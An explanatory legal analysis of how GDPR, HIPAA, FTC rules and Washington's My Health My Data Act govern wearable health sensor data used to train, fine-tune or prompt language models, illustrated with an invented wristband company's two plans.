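# How GDPR and HIPAA apply to health-related sensor data used in AI models

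## How body readings reach language models, and the two laws in outline

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on personal data and has applied since May 2018. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is a 1996 United States law whose rules govern how hospitals, insurers and the companies working for them handle patients' information. Both laws were written before language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came into general use, but both can apply when someone gives such a model sensor data. Sensor data here means measurements that a watch, ring, patch or glucose monitor takes of a person's body or movement, together with the scores computed from them.

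The share of US adults who track their health with a wearable rose from 30.2% in 2020 to 41.1% in 2024, according to survey figures cited in *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to Apple Health data in July 2026, it said in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to the chatbot.

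### What a wearable measures

Ferrara (2024), in *Large Language Models for Wearable Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, sorts wearable sensors by what they measure: vital signs such as pulse and heart rhythm, movement, the surroundings (temperature, light), and body chemistry such as glucose. Many watches combine several of these sensors.

Sensors produce raw signals. The main one on the wrist is optical. The device shines light into the skin and measures how much returns, which changes as blood pulses through. Few people want to look at this signal, so software turns it into derived figures, such as a resting heart rate or a step count. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for Google's Fitbit Sense 2 and Pixel Watch 2. An algorithm reads the heart rate from the optical signal once a second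 and averages it over each minute. Other algorithms work out how much the gaps between beats vary, how the arm moves and how warm the skin is. Five sensors yield 34 figures. Google does not keep the raw signal, to save battery and storage.

Some derived figures are more reliable than others. A sleep stage, for instance, is an algorithm's estimate from movement and heart rate. *Temporal and Behaviour-Aware Multimodal Modelling for Hour-Ahead Hypoglycaemia Prediction During Ramadan Fasting* combined a glucose reading every five minutes with minute-by-minute data from a Huawei wristband. It treated the band's sleep stages and blood-oxygen values as device estimates, not clinical measurements. The wristband data were typically 50% to 70% complete, mostly because people took the band off.

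An inference is a conclusion about the wearer that no sensor measured, such as possible sleep apnoea. Narayanswamy and colleagues tested their model on 35 targets, most of them inferences, including hypertension, diabetes, depression scores, smoking, disability and whether the person was on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. *The digital body*, Pizzotti's analysis for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, adds mood and stress to the list. Accuracy varies. For 30 of the targets, Narayanswamy and colleagues also tried a simple prediction from demographic details alone, and their model beat it on 24 but not on the other six. They offer the predictions for screening, not as diagnoses. A company that has deleted every raw signal may still hold figures from which it, or anyone with a copy, can make a fair guess at an illness.

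### Four routes into a model

Readings reach a model through training from scratch, fine-tuning, a prompt, or an app connector. These routes differ in whether the readings change the model and how many organisations end up with a copy of the data.

Training from scratch means starting with an empty model and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it does well on a large body of data. The biggest published example with wearables is Google's SensorFM, built by Narayanswamy and colleagues. They took ten weeks of readings from each of five million Fitbit and Pixel Watch users in more than 100 countries, hid parts of the record, and trained the model to fill in the gaps. They report a total of over one trillion minutes, but ten weeks from five million people is only about half that, so they presumably counted each sensor separately. The users had agreed to let Google use their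 de-identified data for research and product development. *SensorLM* (2025), a paper on an earlier Google model that links readings to written descriptions, reproduces the Fitbit consent wording, which lets the company use the data to "research and develop new health and wellness products and services".

Apple's counterpart had fewer participants and used a different kind of data. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) used about 2.5 billion hours of data from 161,855 US participants in the Apple Heart and Movement Study, all of whom had given informed consent. They trained on hourly summaries of 27 derived measures, including resting heart rate, walking speed and blood oxygen, rather than on raw signals. They reasoned that health states such as pregnancy show up more in behaviour over days and weeks than in any one second of pulse data.

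SensorFM and Apple's model turn readings into numbers that other software can use, but neither is a language model. To produce text, Google's team put SensorFM's predictions in a prompt to Gemini, its language model, and asked for health summaries of 31 real people. Four clinicians rated these summaries above ones written without the predictions. The team found no statistically significant difference between them and summaries that used the people's actual diagnoses and test results, though 31 profiles is a small sample for that comparison. The developer on this route stores the collected readings, any diagnoses or questionnaires that go with them, and the finished model.

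Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Tan and colleagues, at the University of Chicago and two other universities, used Fitbit records from 1,500 adults in All of Us, a US research programme that opens its data to approved researchers. They had 36,657 daily records, covering 14 to 60 consecutive days per person. They fine-tuned three small open models on records from 1,200 of these people and kept the other 300 people's records for testing. They wanted to build a sleep adviser small enough to run locally, so that a user's readings would not have to go to an outside service.

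Their method shows how one project can use two routes. The team first prompted agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol to analyse the records and write guidance, then tuned small models on those examples, which was a separate use of the same readings. The smallest tuned model beat GPT-5.6-Sol on every measure the team applied, but the example guidance for all 1,500 cases came from the same GPT-5.6-Sol pipeline, which gives an advantage to a model trained to imitate it. Whoever does the tuning stores the training set and the adjusted model. If the work runs on a provider's service, the provider also receives the training file.

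Prompting gives data to a trained model to get an answer, without changing the model's parameters. A wearer can paste in a week of sleep scores by hand, but more often an app retrieves the readings when a question requires them. In *Bloom* (2025), a coaching app for the iPhone, the language model can request a type of reading, a date and a level of detail (day, week or month). The phone runs the query on its own health store and sends the model only the aggregated result, as text, so the full record stays on the phone.

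*The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger-scale system from Google. The researchers arranged existing Gemini 2 models into three specialists without training a new model. One specialist writes and runs code to analyse the wearer's data. They evaluated the system with wearable records, blood tests and questionnaires from 1,165 people. When a user asks a question like "am I getting more fit?", the model first receives a summary of how the data are laid out, then plans an analysis, and the code does the arithmetic.

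Prompting a language model with health data tends to increase the number of parties that hold the data. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a pilot in which seven students uploaded their Apple Health exports to a web service. The service computed daily figures and predictions of stress, soreness and injury risk, then used outside providers to access a language model. The students had the original data, the service had the uploads and predictions, and the providers received whatever was in the prompts. The service also logged how long the students typed and when they paused or switched tabs, adding information about them that their wearables had not supplied. What a provider keeps depends on its contract. Many retain some data to improve their models or diagnose faults, according to *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter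 of a training course on the EU's code-sharing site.

Running the model on the wearer's own hardware removes the provider from the chain. *HiMe* (2026) presents a health agent that people can host themselves. Zhu, Howson and Nevado-Holgado (2026) attribute the limited use of language models in day-to-day digital health mainly to privacy worries about remote servers, in *Empowering digital health management with on-device large language models for glucose prediction*.

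An app connector links a health account to a chatbot and gives the chatbot's operator an automatically updated copy of the data, rather than a single upload. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can use Apple Health data and linked medical records in any conversation, and by default it asks each time. OpenAI stores the synced data, the conversations, and any "memories" ChatGPT forms from those conversations. If the user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but readings quoted in a chat remain until the user deletes the chat.

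The terms of such a link can change quickly. At the July launch, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on the connected data or on conversations using them, regardless of the user's settings. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, now excludes only the synced data. Depending on the user's settings, OpenAI may use conversations that refer to those data, and content derived from the data, to improve its models. For some users, the connector has therefore become a route into training as well as prompting. For example, a resting heart rate that ChatGPT repeats in an answer can be used in training, although the synced record it came from cannot.

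### The two laws

The GDPR applies to personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, largely regardless of what type of organisation holds it. A fitness-band maker that keeps a pulse record under a wearer's account holds personal data just as a hospital would, and stricter rules apply if the record reveals something about the wearer's health. The GDPR can also apply to companies outside the EU that sell to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour.

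Most of the duties fall on the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the processor, which uses them on the controller's instructions under a contract. A firm's role depends on the use, so the same firm can be a controller for one use and a processor for another. According to *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a model developer is likely to be the controller for the personal data it trains on. A provider that only returns answers to a band maker's prompts would normally be the band maker's processor. If it also keeps those prompts to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that use because it has chosen the purpose. The band maker is responsible for its choice of provider but often cannot change how the provider's system retains data.

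Whether HIPAA applies depends on which organisation holds the data. It binds covered entities (health plans, clearinghouses, and providers that bill electronically) and their business associates, the companies that handle patient information on their behalf. Identifiable health information that these organisations hold is protected health information, or PHI. If a hospital collects a pulse of 58 through a monitoring programme, that reading is PHI, but the same reading from the same model of band, bought in a shop and synced to the maker's app, ordinarily falls outside HIPAA. Other US laws may apply, such as Washington State's My Health My Data Act and Nevada's law on consumer health data, both of which OpenAI cites in its notice.

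Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs a legal ground from a fixed list, and health data need a further exception. HIPAA, by contrast, lets a hospital use PHI for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking the patient, but requires the patient's written authorisation for most other purposes. The European rules may change, because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, was still under negotiation in December 2026.

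### The wristband example

An invented company helps show how the rules interact. It sells a wristband that records pulse, movement and sleep, and has 20,000 wearers in Germany and 40,000 in the United States. Of the US wearers, 5,000 received the band from a hospital's monitoring programme and 35,000 bought it themselves. The hardware and the types of readings it records are the same for everyone.

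The company has two plans. Plan (a) is a feature that answers wearers' questions, such as why they slept badly this week, by sending 30 days of their readings to a US model provider in a prompt. Plan (b) is to fine-tune a model on two years of readings from all 60,000 wearers, which involves far more data. At one value a minute, 30 days of pulse readings is 43,200 values for the one wearer who asked. Two years is about 1.05 million values per wearer and some 63 billion in total, mostly from wearers who will never have asked a question.

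The company faces its decisions in roughly this order:

1. Which law covers which wearers. HIPAA may reach the hospital's 5,000 and other US laws the remaining 35,000, while the GDPR is the law to check for the 20,000 in Germany, along with whether their readings count as health data.
2. What permits each plan. Permission to answer a wearer's question does not automatically stretch to building a product from that wearer's history.
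3. How much data the model may receive, for example whether daily averages would do in place of minute-by-minute values.
4. How to secure the readings, and whom to tell if they leak.
5. Whether the company can remove identity from the two-year set so thoroughly that the law no longer governs it.
6. Whether the fine-tuned model itself still contains personal data, which bears on what the company must do if a wearer asks for deletion.
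7. Whether the German wearers' readings may go to a model provider in the United States at all, and on what terms.

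## Deciding whether HIPAA covers the readings

Of the wristband company's 60,000 wearers, 40,000 live in the United States. Whether HIPAA protects their readings depends on who holds the readings and on whose behalf, and hardly at all on what the readings reveal. Congress passed HIPAA in 1996 to make health insurance easier to keep and claims cheaper to process. It also told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write privacy standards if Congress did not pass a privacy law within a set time (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Congress missed the deadline, so HHS wrote the Privacy Rule, but it had authority over only the organisations named in the statute, which are those involved in insurance claims. Fitness trackers were not yet around when HIPAA passed, according to the federal office for health information technology (ONC, 2016), and Congress has not added their makers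 to the list since.

### Three questions from the definitions

The definitions are in section 160.103 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and each builds on the one before:

- Health information is information about a person's past, present or future health, care, or payment for care. It counts only if it comes from or has reached a body on a fixed list: a provider, health plan, clearinghouse, employer, life insurer, school, university or public health authority.
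- Individually identifiable health information also identifies the person, or gives a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to do so. The list of bodies is shorter here: providers, plans, employers and clearinghouses.
- Protected health information (PHI) is individually identifiable health information in any form, spoken, written or electronic. The definition leaves out certain student records, information about people who died more than 50 years ago, and employment records that a covered entity holds as an employer.

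Only covered entities and business associates have HIPAA duties towards PHI. For a set of sensor readings, the definitions therefore come down to three questions:

1. Do the readings relate to someone's health, care or payment for care?
2. Do they identify that person, or could someone reasonably use them to do so?
3. Does a covered entity hold them, or does another company hold them on a covered entity's behalf?

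If the answer to all three is yes, and none of the exclusions applies, the readings are PHI.

Pulse readings plainly relate to health. They are identifiable if the company stores them under a name or email address. Removing those may not be enough to de-identify the readings, because HIPAA's list of identifiers also includes device serial numbers. Most disputes about wearables are therefore about who holds the data.

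A doctor or hospital is a covered entity only if it sends health information electronically in connection with certain standard transactions, mainly insurance claims. A clinic that takes only cash and never files an electronic claim is outside HIPAA. HHS also treats a provider as covered when a billing service sends the electronic claims for it, according to commentary reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*. A device maker could become a covered entity in the same way. If the wristband company opened an online clinic and billed insurers electronically, the clinic would itself be a covered entity.

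A business associate is a company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI on behalf of a covered entity or another business associate. A company that does this work is a business associate whether or not it has signed a contract, so one that handles PHI for a hospital without a business associate agreement is violating HIPAA.

### One heart-rate trace in four situations

In this example, a wearable records one person's pulse once a minute for a week, producing 10,080 readings. On three of the nights, the rate jumps above 130 beats per minute while the wearer is lying still. The readings are the same in each of the following cases.

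In the simplest case, the wearer bought the band in a shop and syncs it to the company's app. The trace relates to health and the account identifies the wearer, but no covered entity is involved, so HIPAA does not apply to the company or to the model provider that receives the trace when the wearer asks about it. This is true even if the model answers that the pattern could be atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. This is the case for the company's 35,000 retail customers in the United States, though Federal Trade Commission rules and state laws may protect them.

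Suppose a hospital gives the wearer the same band after heart surgery, and pays the company to collect the readings and display them to its nurses. The readings are PHI from the moment they reach the company, because the company receives them on the hospital's behalf. The company is a business associate for all 5,000 wearers in the hospital's programme. If the hospital had only bought the bands, and the patients' phones had sent the readings straight to the hospital's server, the company would have been an equipment seller with no PHI and no HIPAA duties.

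When a wearer who bought the band in a shop sends the trace to a doctor who bills electronically, the doctor's copy becomes PHI on arrival, but the band company's copy does not. If the doctor then puts the trace into a language model, the model provider is handling PHI for a covered entity, which it would not be if the wearer put the same trace into the same model at home.

In HHS's (2016) scenarios for app developers, a developer becomes a business associate when a doctor contracts with it to monitor patients, because it is then working for the doctor. It does not become one merely because a doctor recommends its app, a patient uses the app to send the doctor a report, or the app is linked to the doctor's record system at the patient's request.

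In the last case, the trace starts in the hospital's record, and the patient asks the hospital to send it to an app. The hospital's copy remains PHI. The app's copy loses HIPAA protection on arrival if the app's developer is neither a covered entity nor a business associate, according to HHS's *The access right, health apps, & APIs*. The hospital is not liable for what the app does next and needs no business associate agreement with the developer. It generally may not refuse the request because it distrusts the app, for instance because the app does not encrypt stored data. But if the hospital offers the app, or another company offers it on the hospital's behalf, the developer is a business associate and the trace remains PHI in the app.

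In *Ciox Health v. Azar* (2020), a federal court held that patients' right to have a provider send records to a third party, such as an app, covers only electronic copies of what is in an electronic health record. Patients can still obtain other records themselves and upload them. A summary that a nurse has filed in the hospital's system is clearly part of the electronic health record. It is less clear whether the full minute-by-minute trace is, if it is stored in the wristband company's cloud and nurses view it only on a separate dashboard.

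### When the model provider becomes a business associate

Plan (a), the question-answering feature, sends 30 days of readings to a US model provider. For the hospital's 5,000 patients, the provider is a subcontractor of the wristband company and therefore a business associate too, as is any cloud host that stores the prompts. Each company in the chain needs an agreement with the next, and the agreement must also state what the provider may do with the readings.

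HHS recognises a narrow exception for conduits, such as the postal service and internet carriers, that move information without looking at it beyond what delivery requires. It treats a cloud host as a business associate even if the host stores only encrypted PHI and has no key. A model provider would have trouble qualifying for the exception even if it deleted every prompt within seconds, because it processes the trace in readable form to compute an answer.

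Being a business associate has legal consequences beyond the contract. HHS can hold a business associate directly liable for using or disclosing PHI in a way that its agreement or the Privacy Rule does not allow, as the commentary in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* explains. HHS can also hold it liable for failing to hand over PHI that a covered entity needs to meet a patient's request for an electronic copy. If a hospital patient asks for two years of readings and the wristband company fails to hand them over, both the company and the hospital could face legal consequences.

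### The November 2026 Privacy Rule

In November 2026, HHS issued a rule to make it easier for patients to move their records to apps. HHS had proposed it in January 2021. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 19 November and takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the government's audit office. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that covered entities have 180 days from the effective date to comply, and longer to change some business associate agreements. *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026), an article in an investors' newsletter, gives the compliance date as 19 July 2027.

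The main change is a shorter deadline for answering a patient's request for records. A covered entity must answer as soon as practicable and within 15 calendar days, down from 30. It can extend this once, by up to 30 days, if it explains the delay in writing within the original 15. If one of the hospital's patients asked for the heart-rate trace on 1 August 2027, the hospital would have until 16 August, or until 15 September with an extension. Under the old rule, which allowed 30 days plus a 30-day extension, it would have had until 30 September.

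The rule also bars hospitals from charging patients to open or save their electronic records through the hospital's portal, a certified API (a standard software link between systems) or a personal health application, according to Gayed. Hospitals may not require a burdensome identity check when an easier one is practicable.

HHS has now formally defined "personal health application." Pennic describes these as apps that consumers direct and that no covered entity or business associate manages, so the definition describes software outside HIPAA. It establishes when a hospital must send records free of charge, and the duties that Pennic and Gayed list fall on covered entities, not on the apps. HHS probably could not have imposed duties on the apps, because it says in the commentary in Bricker Graydon's collection that its jurisdiction under the statute covers only health plans, clearinghouses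 and providers that bill electronically. Congress later extended HIPAA's duties to business associates, but not to apps that patients choose for themselves.

Some of these apps have accepted similar duties by contract. Pennic's examples include apps that fetch a person's own records through TEFCA, a federally backed network for exchanging medical records. TEFCA's common agreement requires these apps to obtain consent, encrypt the data and report breaches. Apps that receive records another way have not agreed to these terms.

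In GAO's summary, HHS described the changes as promoting the sharing of health information "while continuing to protect its privacy and security". That is true of the copy that stays with the hospital, but the rule also makes it faster and cheaper to move a copy into an app, outside HIPAA's protection. *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, said she was "convinced" that the rule would improve data sharing and care coordination. Kristen Valdes, the head of the records company b.well, welcomed the rule but pressed for simpler identity checks and for records in a form that AI can use, according to Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026).

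Under the new rule, readings can also lose HIPAA protection without any request from the patient. A covered entity may now disclose PHI without written authorisation to social services agencies, community organisations and home-care providers to coordinate an individual's care. Gayed gives the example of an insurer talking to a housing agency about a diabetic patient who keeps missing appointments. A housing agency is usually not a covered entity, so HIPAA would not usually govern what it did with any glucose readings it received, including pasting them into a chatbot.

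### ChatGPT Health and similar products

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 (Fortune, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*, 2026). It was a separate area within ChatGPT where people could connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal. At first people had to join a waitlist, which excluded those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*. On 23 July OpenAI opened the feature to all US users aged 18 and over, on the web and on iPhones.

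A user can bring the heart-rate trace into ChatGPT in two ways, and HIPAA does not cover it there in either case. If the trace comes from a shop-bought band through Apple Health, it was never PHI. If it comes from a hospital's record, it was PHI until it left the hospital at the patient's direction. OpenAI obtains such records through b.well, the company Valdes heads. OpenAI holds both kinds of data for the user, not the hospital, so it is not the hospital's business associate.

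The user instead has OpenAI's promises, made in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, to keep health conversations in a separate, specially encrypted space and not to train its foundation models on them. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) found both demand for the product and worries about privacy and safety. OpenAI has since loosened both commitments, with the July launch and the November change to its privacy notice.

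Under HIPAA, a hospital could not have done the same by rewriting its privacy notice. In most cases, it needs each patient's written authorisation to give their readings to a technology company to improve that company's general product, and HHS can fine it for sharing them without that authorisation. A consumer company that breaks a promise may face action under consumer-protection law, but it has more freedom to change the promise for the future.

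HIPAA is not stronger on every point. It gives patients no general right to have their records deleted, and state law often requires hospitals to keep them for years. OpenAI has promised to delete synced data after a user disconnects the account. A patient who cares most about being able to delete their data may therefore be better off with the chatbot than with the hospital, provided they also delete any conversations that quote the data.

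In January 2026, OpenAI's rival Anthropic launched a comparable feature that let paying US subscribers connect health records, laboratory results and phone health data to its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic said at the launch that users had to opt in and could withdraw access at any time, and that it would not use their health data for training. OpenAI made the same commitment on training that month. Anthropic also holds the data for the user, so its commitment is likewise a company policy, not a HIPAA duty.

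OpenAI also sells a version of ChatGPT to hospitals and signs business associate agreements with them. If a nurse enters the trace there, OpenAI is a business associate for that copy. If the patient enters it in the consumer product, OpenAI has no HIPAA duties for that second copy, even if similar models produce both answers. Congress may narrow this difference. *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a Senate committee advanced a bill that would create HIPAA-like rules for data from wearables and health apps.

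### Where the answer is still unclear

Whether HIPAA covers readings from an employer wellness programme depends on whether the programme is part of the employer's group health plan. The employer is not a covered entity, but the plan usually is, unless it has fewer than 50 participants and the employer runs it without outside help. If a firm gives its staff the wristband as part of such a covered plan and rewards walking with lower premiums, the readings are PHI. They are not PHI if the personnel department runs the programme separately and hands out gift cards. HHS likewise says in *Personal Health Records and the HIPAA Privacy Rule* that health records an employer offers separately from its group health plan fall outside the Privacy Rule.

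Real programmes can be harder to classify. One vendor may use the same app and login to run a step challenge for the personnel department and a diabetes programme for the health plan. The employee sees no difference, and the contracts may not specify which programme a given reading belongs to. The wristband company would need to ask the employer which readings belong to the plan's programme before accepting the data, because it becomes a business associate only for the data it handles for the plan.

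Accounts that combine hospital and consumer use raise a similar problem. The HHS scenarios cover a developer that supplies one version of an app to a health plan and sells another directly to the public. The developer is a business associate only for the plan's version, as long as it keeps the two sets of information separate. None covers an account that changes from one use to the other.

This could easily happen to the wristband company. A patient completes the hospital's 90-day programme, keeps the band and continues to use the same account. The company collected the readings from days 1 to 90 for the hospital, and those from day 91 onwards for the wearer. When the company's work for the hospital ends, their agreement will normally require it to return or destroy the PHI if feasible, but the wearer may want to keep the full history. If the patient asks for a copy of the first 90 days in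 a consumer account, HIPAA arguably no longer covers that copy, just as it wouldn't cover a record sent to any other app. If the company just leaves the old readings in the account, it is probably still holding the hospital's PHI. The company would be in a much better position if the patient had requested the copy and there was a record of the date.

Model providers that serve both markets face this problem with every prompt. A provider is a business associate when the wristband company sends it a hospital patient's trace, but not when the company sends it a retail customer's. If both go through one account without labels, the provider cannot tell them apart, so it is safest to treat everything as PHI. That is expensive but workable for plan (a), where each prompt concerns one person.

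Plan (b) would pool two years of readings from everyone, and HIPAA would still apply to the hospital patients' readings in the pool. The company therefore needs to label each reading at collection with the organisation or person it is collecting for. Without those labels, it could not later separate the hospital's data from the rest, and might have to treat all 40,000 US wearers' readings as PHI before training on any of them.

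## What US law requires when HIPAA does not apply

No single law replaces HIPAA for the 35,000 Americans who bought the wristband themselves. The company must follow the general federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, a federal rule on breaches of health records, and the laws of each wearer's state. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces both federal rules, which mostly require a company to honor what it has told its customers. Washington and a few other states also limit what the company may do with the readings.

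### The FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair practices in almost every line of business. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, as when a company promises to keep pulse readings private and then breaks that promise. A practice is unfair, even if the company promised nothing, if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit to them or to competition outweighs. In two 2023 cases against health apps, the FTC argued that sharing health information for advertising without express consent was unfair in itself, according to *What to Expect from New FTC Leadership on Digital Health Care*.

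The FTC also treats it as unfair for a company to rewrite its privacy policy and apply the new terms to data that customers gave under the old ones. It made that charge in 2023 against 1Health.io, a genetic-testing company, which paid $75,000 to settle. This is a problem for plan (b), which would fine-tune a model on two years of readings. If the company's notice two years ago mentioned only sleep and fitness scores, a new notice that mentions AI training may be enough for future readings, but not for those already stored.

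The FTC's first privacy case under its current chair, Andrew Ferguson, involved a dating app that shared user data with an AI company. In 2014 OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, which builds image-recognition software. According to Global Dating Insights, there was no formal agreement and no limit on what Clarifai could do with the photos. Inside Privacy's *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice* reports that OkCupid also shared location and demographic data, and that one of its founders had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid's privacy policy had ruled out this kind of sharing.

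The FTC opened its investigation in 2019 and announced a settlement on 30 March 2026. OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas admitted no wrongdoing and paid nothing, because the FTC has no power to fine companies for this type of violation. The order forbids them to misrepresent their data practices but does not require them to run a compliance programme or notify the affected users. Both requirements were common in earlier cases, according to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026). Clarifai had held the photos for about twelve years, and the FTC did not accuse it of anything. On 7 April, it certified that it had deleted the photos and the facial-recognition models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

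The FTC used to order such deletions itself. In 2022 Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy data and any algorithms built from them, after the FTC alleged that its Kurbo weight-loss app had collected children's information without their parents' permission. The OkCupid order requires no deletion, and Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* suggests that the agency may be changing course. Commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that no option had been ruled out, but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". A company that trains a model on data it may not be allowed to use could therefore still have to delete the model.

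Some companies delete data without being ordered to. HeHealth sold an app that used AI to look for sexually transmitted infections in users' photos. After FTC staff questioned its health claims and privacy practices, HeHealth agreed to withdraw the app, refund US customers with unfulfilled purchases and delete their personal information, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *AI Powered Detection App Gets FTC Scrutiny*.

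### When sharing readings counts as a breach

In 2009 Congress told the FTC to write a breach notification rule for health records that HIPAA does not cover. The current version is the *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024). Violations carry civil penalties. The maximum was $43,792 per violation per day in 2021 and rises with inflation.

The rule covers companies that offer a "personal health record". This is an electronic record of someone's identifiable health information that has the technical capacity to draw information from more than one source, and that the person manages or the company manages primarily for them. The wristband app qualifies because it takes pulse readings from the band and age and weight from the wearer. It would still qualify if its only second source were the phone's calendar and most wearers never turned that link on. The rule also applies to foreign companies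 and protects both US citizens and residents, so it covers an American living in Berlin with the same band.

Under the rule, a breach is the acquisition of unsecured health information without the individual's authorisation. A company can therefore cause a breach by deliberately giving readings to a business partner if the wearer has not authorised it.

The FTC did not define "authorisation", but it gave examples. Sharing with a service provider is authorised, without a separate opt-in, on three conditions:

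- The provider's work is necessary to run the app, or the customer asked for the service.
- The contract bars the provider from using or sharing the information for any other purpose.
- The company's privacy notice clearly and conspicuously discloses the specific purposes of the sharing.

Plan (a), the question-answering feature, meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on the provider's terms. The FTC's examples of unauthorised sharing include cases where the recipient can use the information to improve its own products, and some model providers keep prompts for that purpose. If 3,000 of the retail customers used the feature without being told about such a clause before the company noticed it, the company would probably have to notify all of them, the FTC, and prominent media in any state where the breach affected 500 or more residents. The rule exempts information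 encrypted to federal standards, but that exemption is very unlikely to apply if the provider uses readable prompts to improve its products.

Plan (b) is harder to classify if the company does the fine-tuning on its own servers, because it then discloses nothing. The FTC wrote in its commentary that a breach could include a company obtaining data for one purpose and later using it for another without the individual's authorisation. Training on old sleep records could fit that description. But the text of the rule uses the word "acquisition", which is an awkward fit for a company's use of data it already has.

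The first two cases under the rule do not settle the point, since both involved data sent to other companies. GoodRx, which sells prescription drug discounts, disclosed users' medications and health conditions to advertising platforms such as Facebook and Google between 2017 and 2020, despite promising not to. It paid $1.5 million. Premom, an ovulation tracker, shared health information with Google and the analytics company AppsFlyer. Its developer paid $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on sharing health data for advertising, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces Second Enforcement Action Under Health Breach Notification Rule*. Both companies also had to ask the recipients to delete the data.

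The rule is open to challenge. By statute, it covers information that a "health care provider" or one of a few other bodies has created or received. The FTC applies it to apps by counting anyone who offers an online tool for tracking vital signs, fitness or sleep as a provider. The commissioners adopted the 2024 version by three votes to two. In dissent, Melissa Holyoak, joined by Ferguson, called the FTC's reasoning a tautology, because the app maker becomes a provider by offering the very app that holds the records. The dissenters accepted that the rule reached GoodRx, which received prescription data from pharmacies. Under their interpretation, the rule might not cover a wristband that gets its data only from the wearer's body. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute, which makes a challenge more likely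 to succeed.

In September 2026 the FTC, now made up entirely of Republican appointees, withdrew the 2021 policy statement in which it first asserted that the rule covers health apps. A spokesperson said the 2024 rule still covers them, according to CyberScoop's *FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers*. The wristband company therefore still has to comply, although the FTC's chair voted against the rule and may not be keen to enforce it.

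### Washington's My Health My Data Act

Washington passed its My Health My Data Act in April 2023, and most companies have had to comply since March 2024. The act has no minimum company size, so it applies to the wristband company even though only about 800 of its 35,000 retail customers would live in Washington if they were distributed like the US population.

The Act defines consumer health data as personal information that can reasonably be linked to a consumer and identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health status. Examples include vital signs, bodily functions, symptoms and measurements of these, so pulse and sleep readings qualify. The definition also covers health information that a company infers from non-health data, including by machine learning. For example, if a company used a wearer's location and shopping history to guess that she was pregnant, the guess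 would be consumer health data.

A company may collect such data only with the consumer's consent for a specified purpose, or to the extent necessary to provide a product or service that the consumer has requested. The Act defines "collect" to include retaining, inferring from, or otherwise processing the data, so the rule applies even if the company already had the readings when it began training. Consent must be opt-in, and accepting general terms of use does not count. To share the data with another business, the company needs separate consent, except to the extent that sharing is necessary to provide the requested product or service. Passing the data to a processor that is bound by contract to follow the company's instructions does not count as sharing. To sell the data, a company needs a signed authorisation, which expires after a year.

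The state attorney general can enforce the Act, and so can individuals, through Washington's general consumer-protection law. A violation automatically counts as an unfair practice, but a private plaintiff must still prove that it injured their business or property. A wearer would find that hard if her only complaint was distress that a model was trained on her sleep data. She has a better chance if she can show that she would have paid less for the band. Courts can triple the damages, up to $25,000. In the first suit under the Act, filed in February 2025, a Washington resident sued Amazon over location data collected through software inside other companies' apps.

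### Is training "necessary to provide the service"?

If training counted as necessary, the company could carry out plan (b) in Washington without asking anyone for consent. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, warns in *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* that training may not count. It says necessity rules may effectively prohibit companies from training models on consumer health data if regulators read the rules narrowly or if the rules make no exception for routine product improvement. The forum is discussing necessity rules in general, not Washington's wording.

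Washington's wording seems to lead to the same result. Plan (a) passes the test, because the model cannot explain a bad week of sleep without that week's data. Plan (b) seems to fail it, because the wearers requested a band that records pulse, movement and sleep, and the band already did that before anyone proposed a new model.

Customer demand for a coaching feature may show that the company needs some people's readings to build a good one, but it hardly shows that the company needs any particular person's, because a model tuned on 59,999 wearers would be about as good as one tuned on 60,000. The company has a stronger argument for needing a wearer's data if it tunes a model only on her history, at her request, to advise only her. For the pooled model, the company should ask for consent and leave out the Washington wearers who do not give it.

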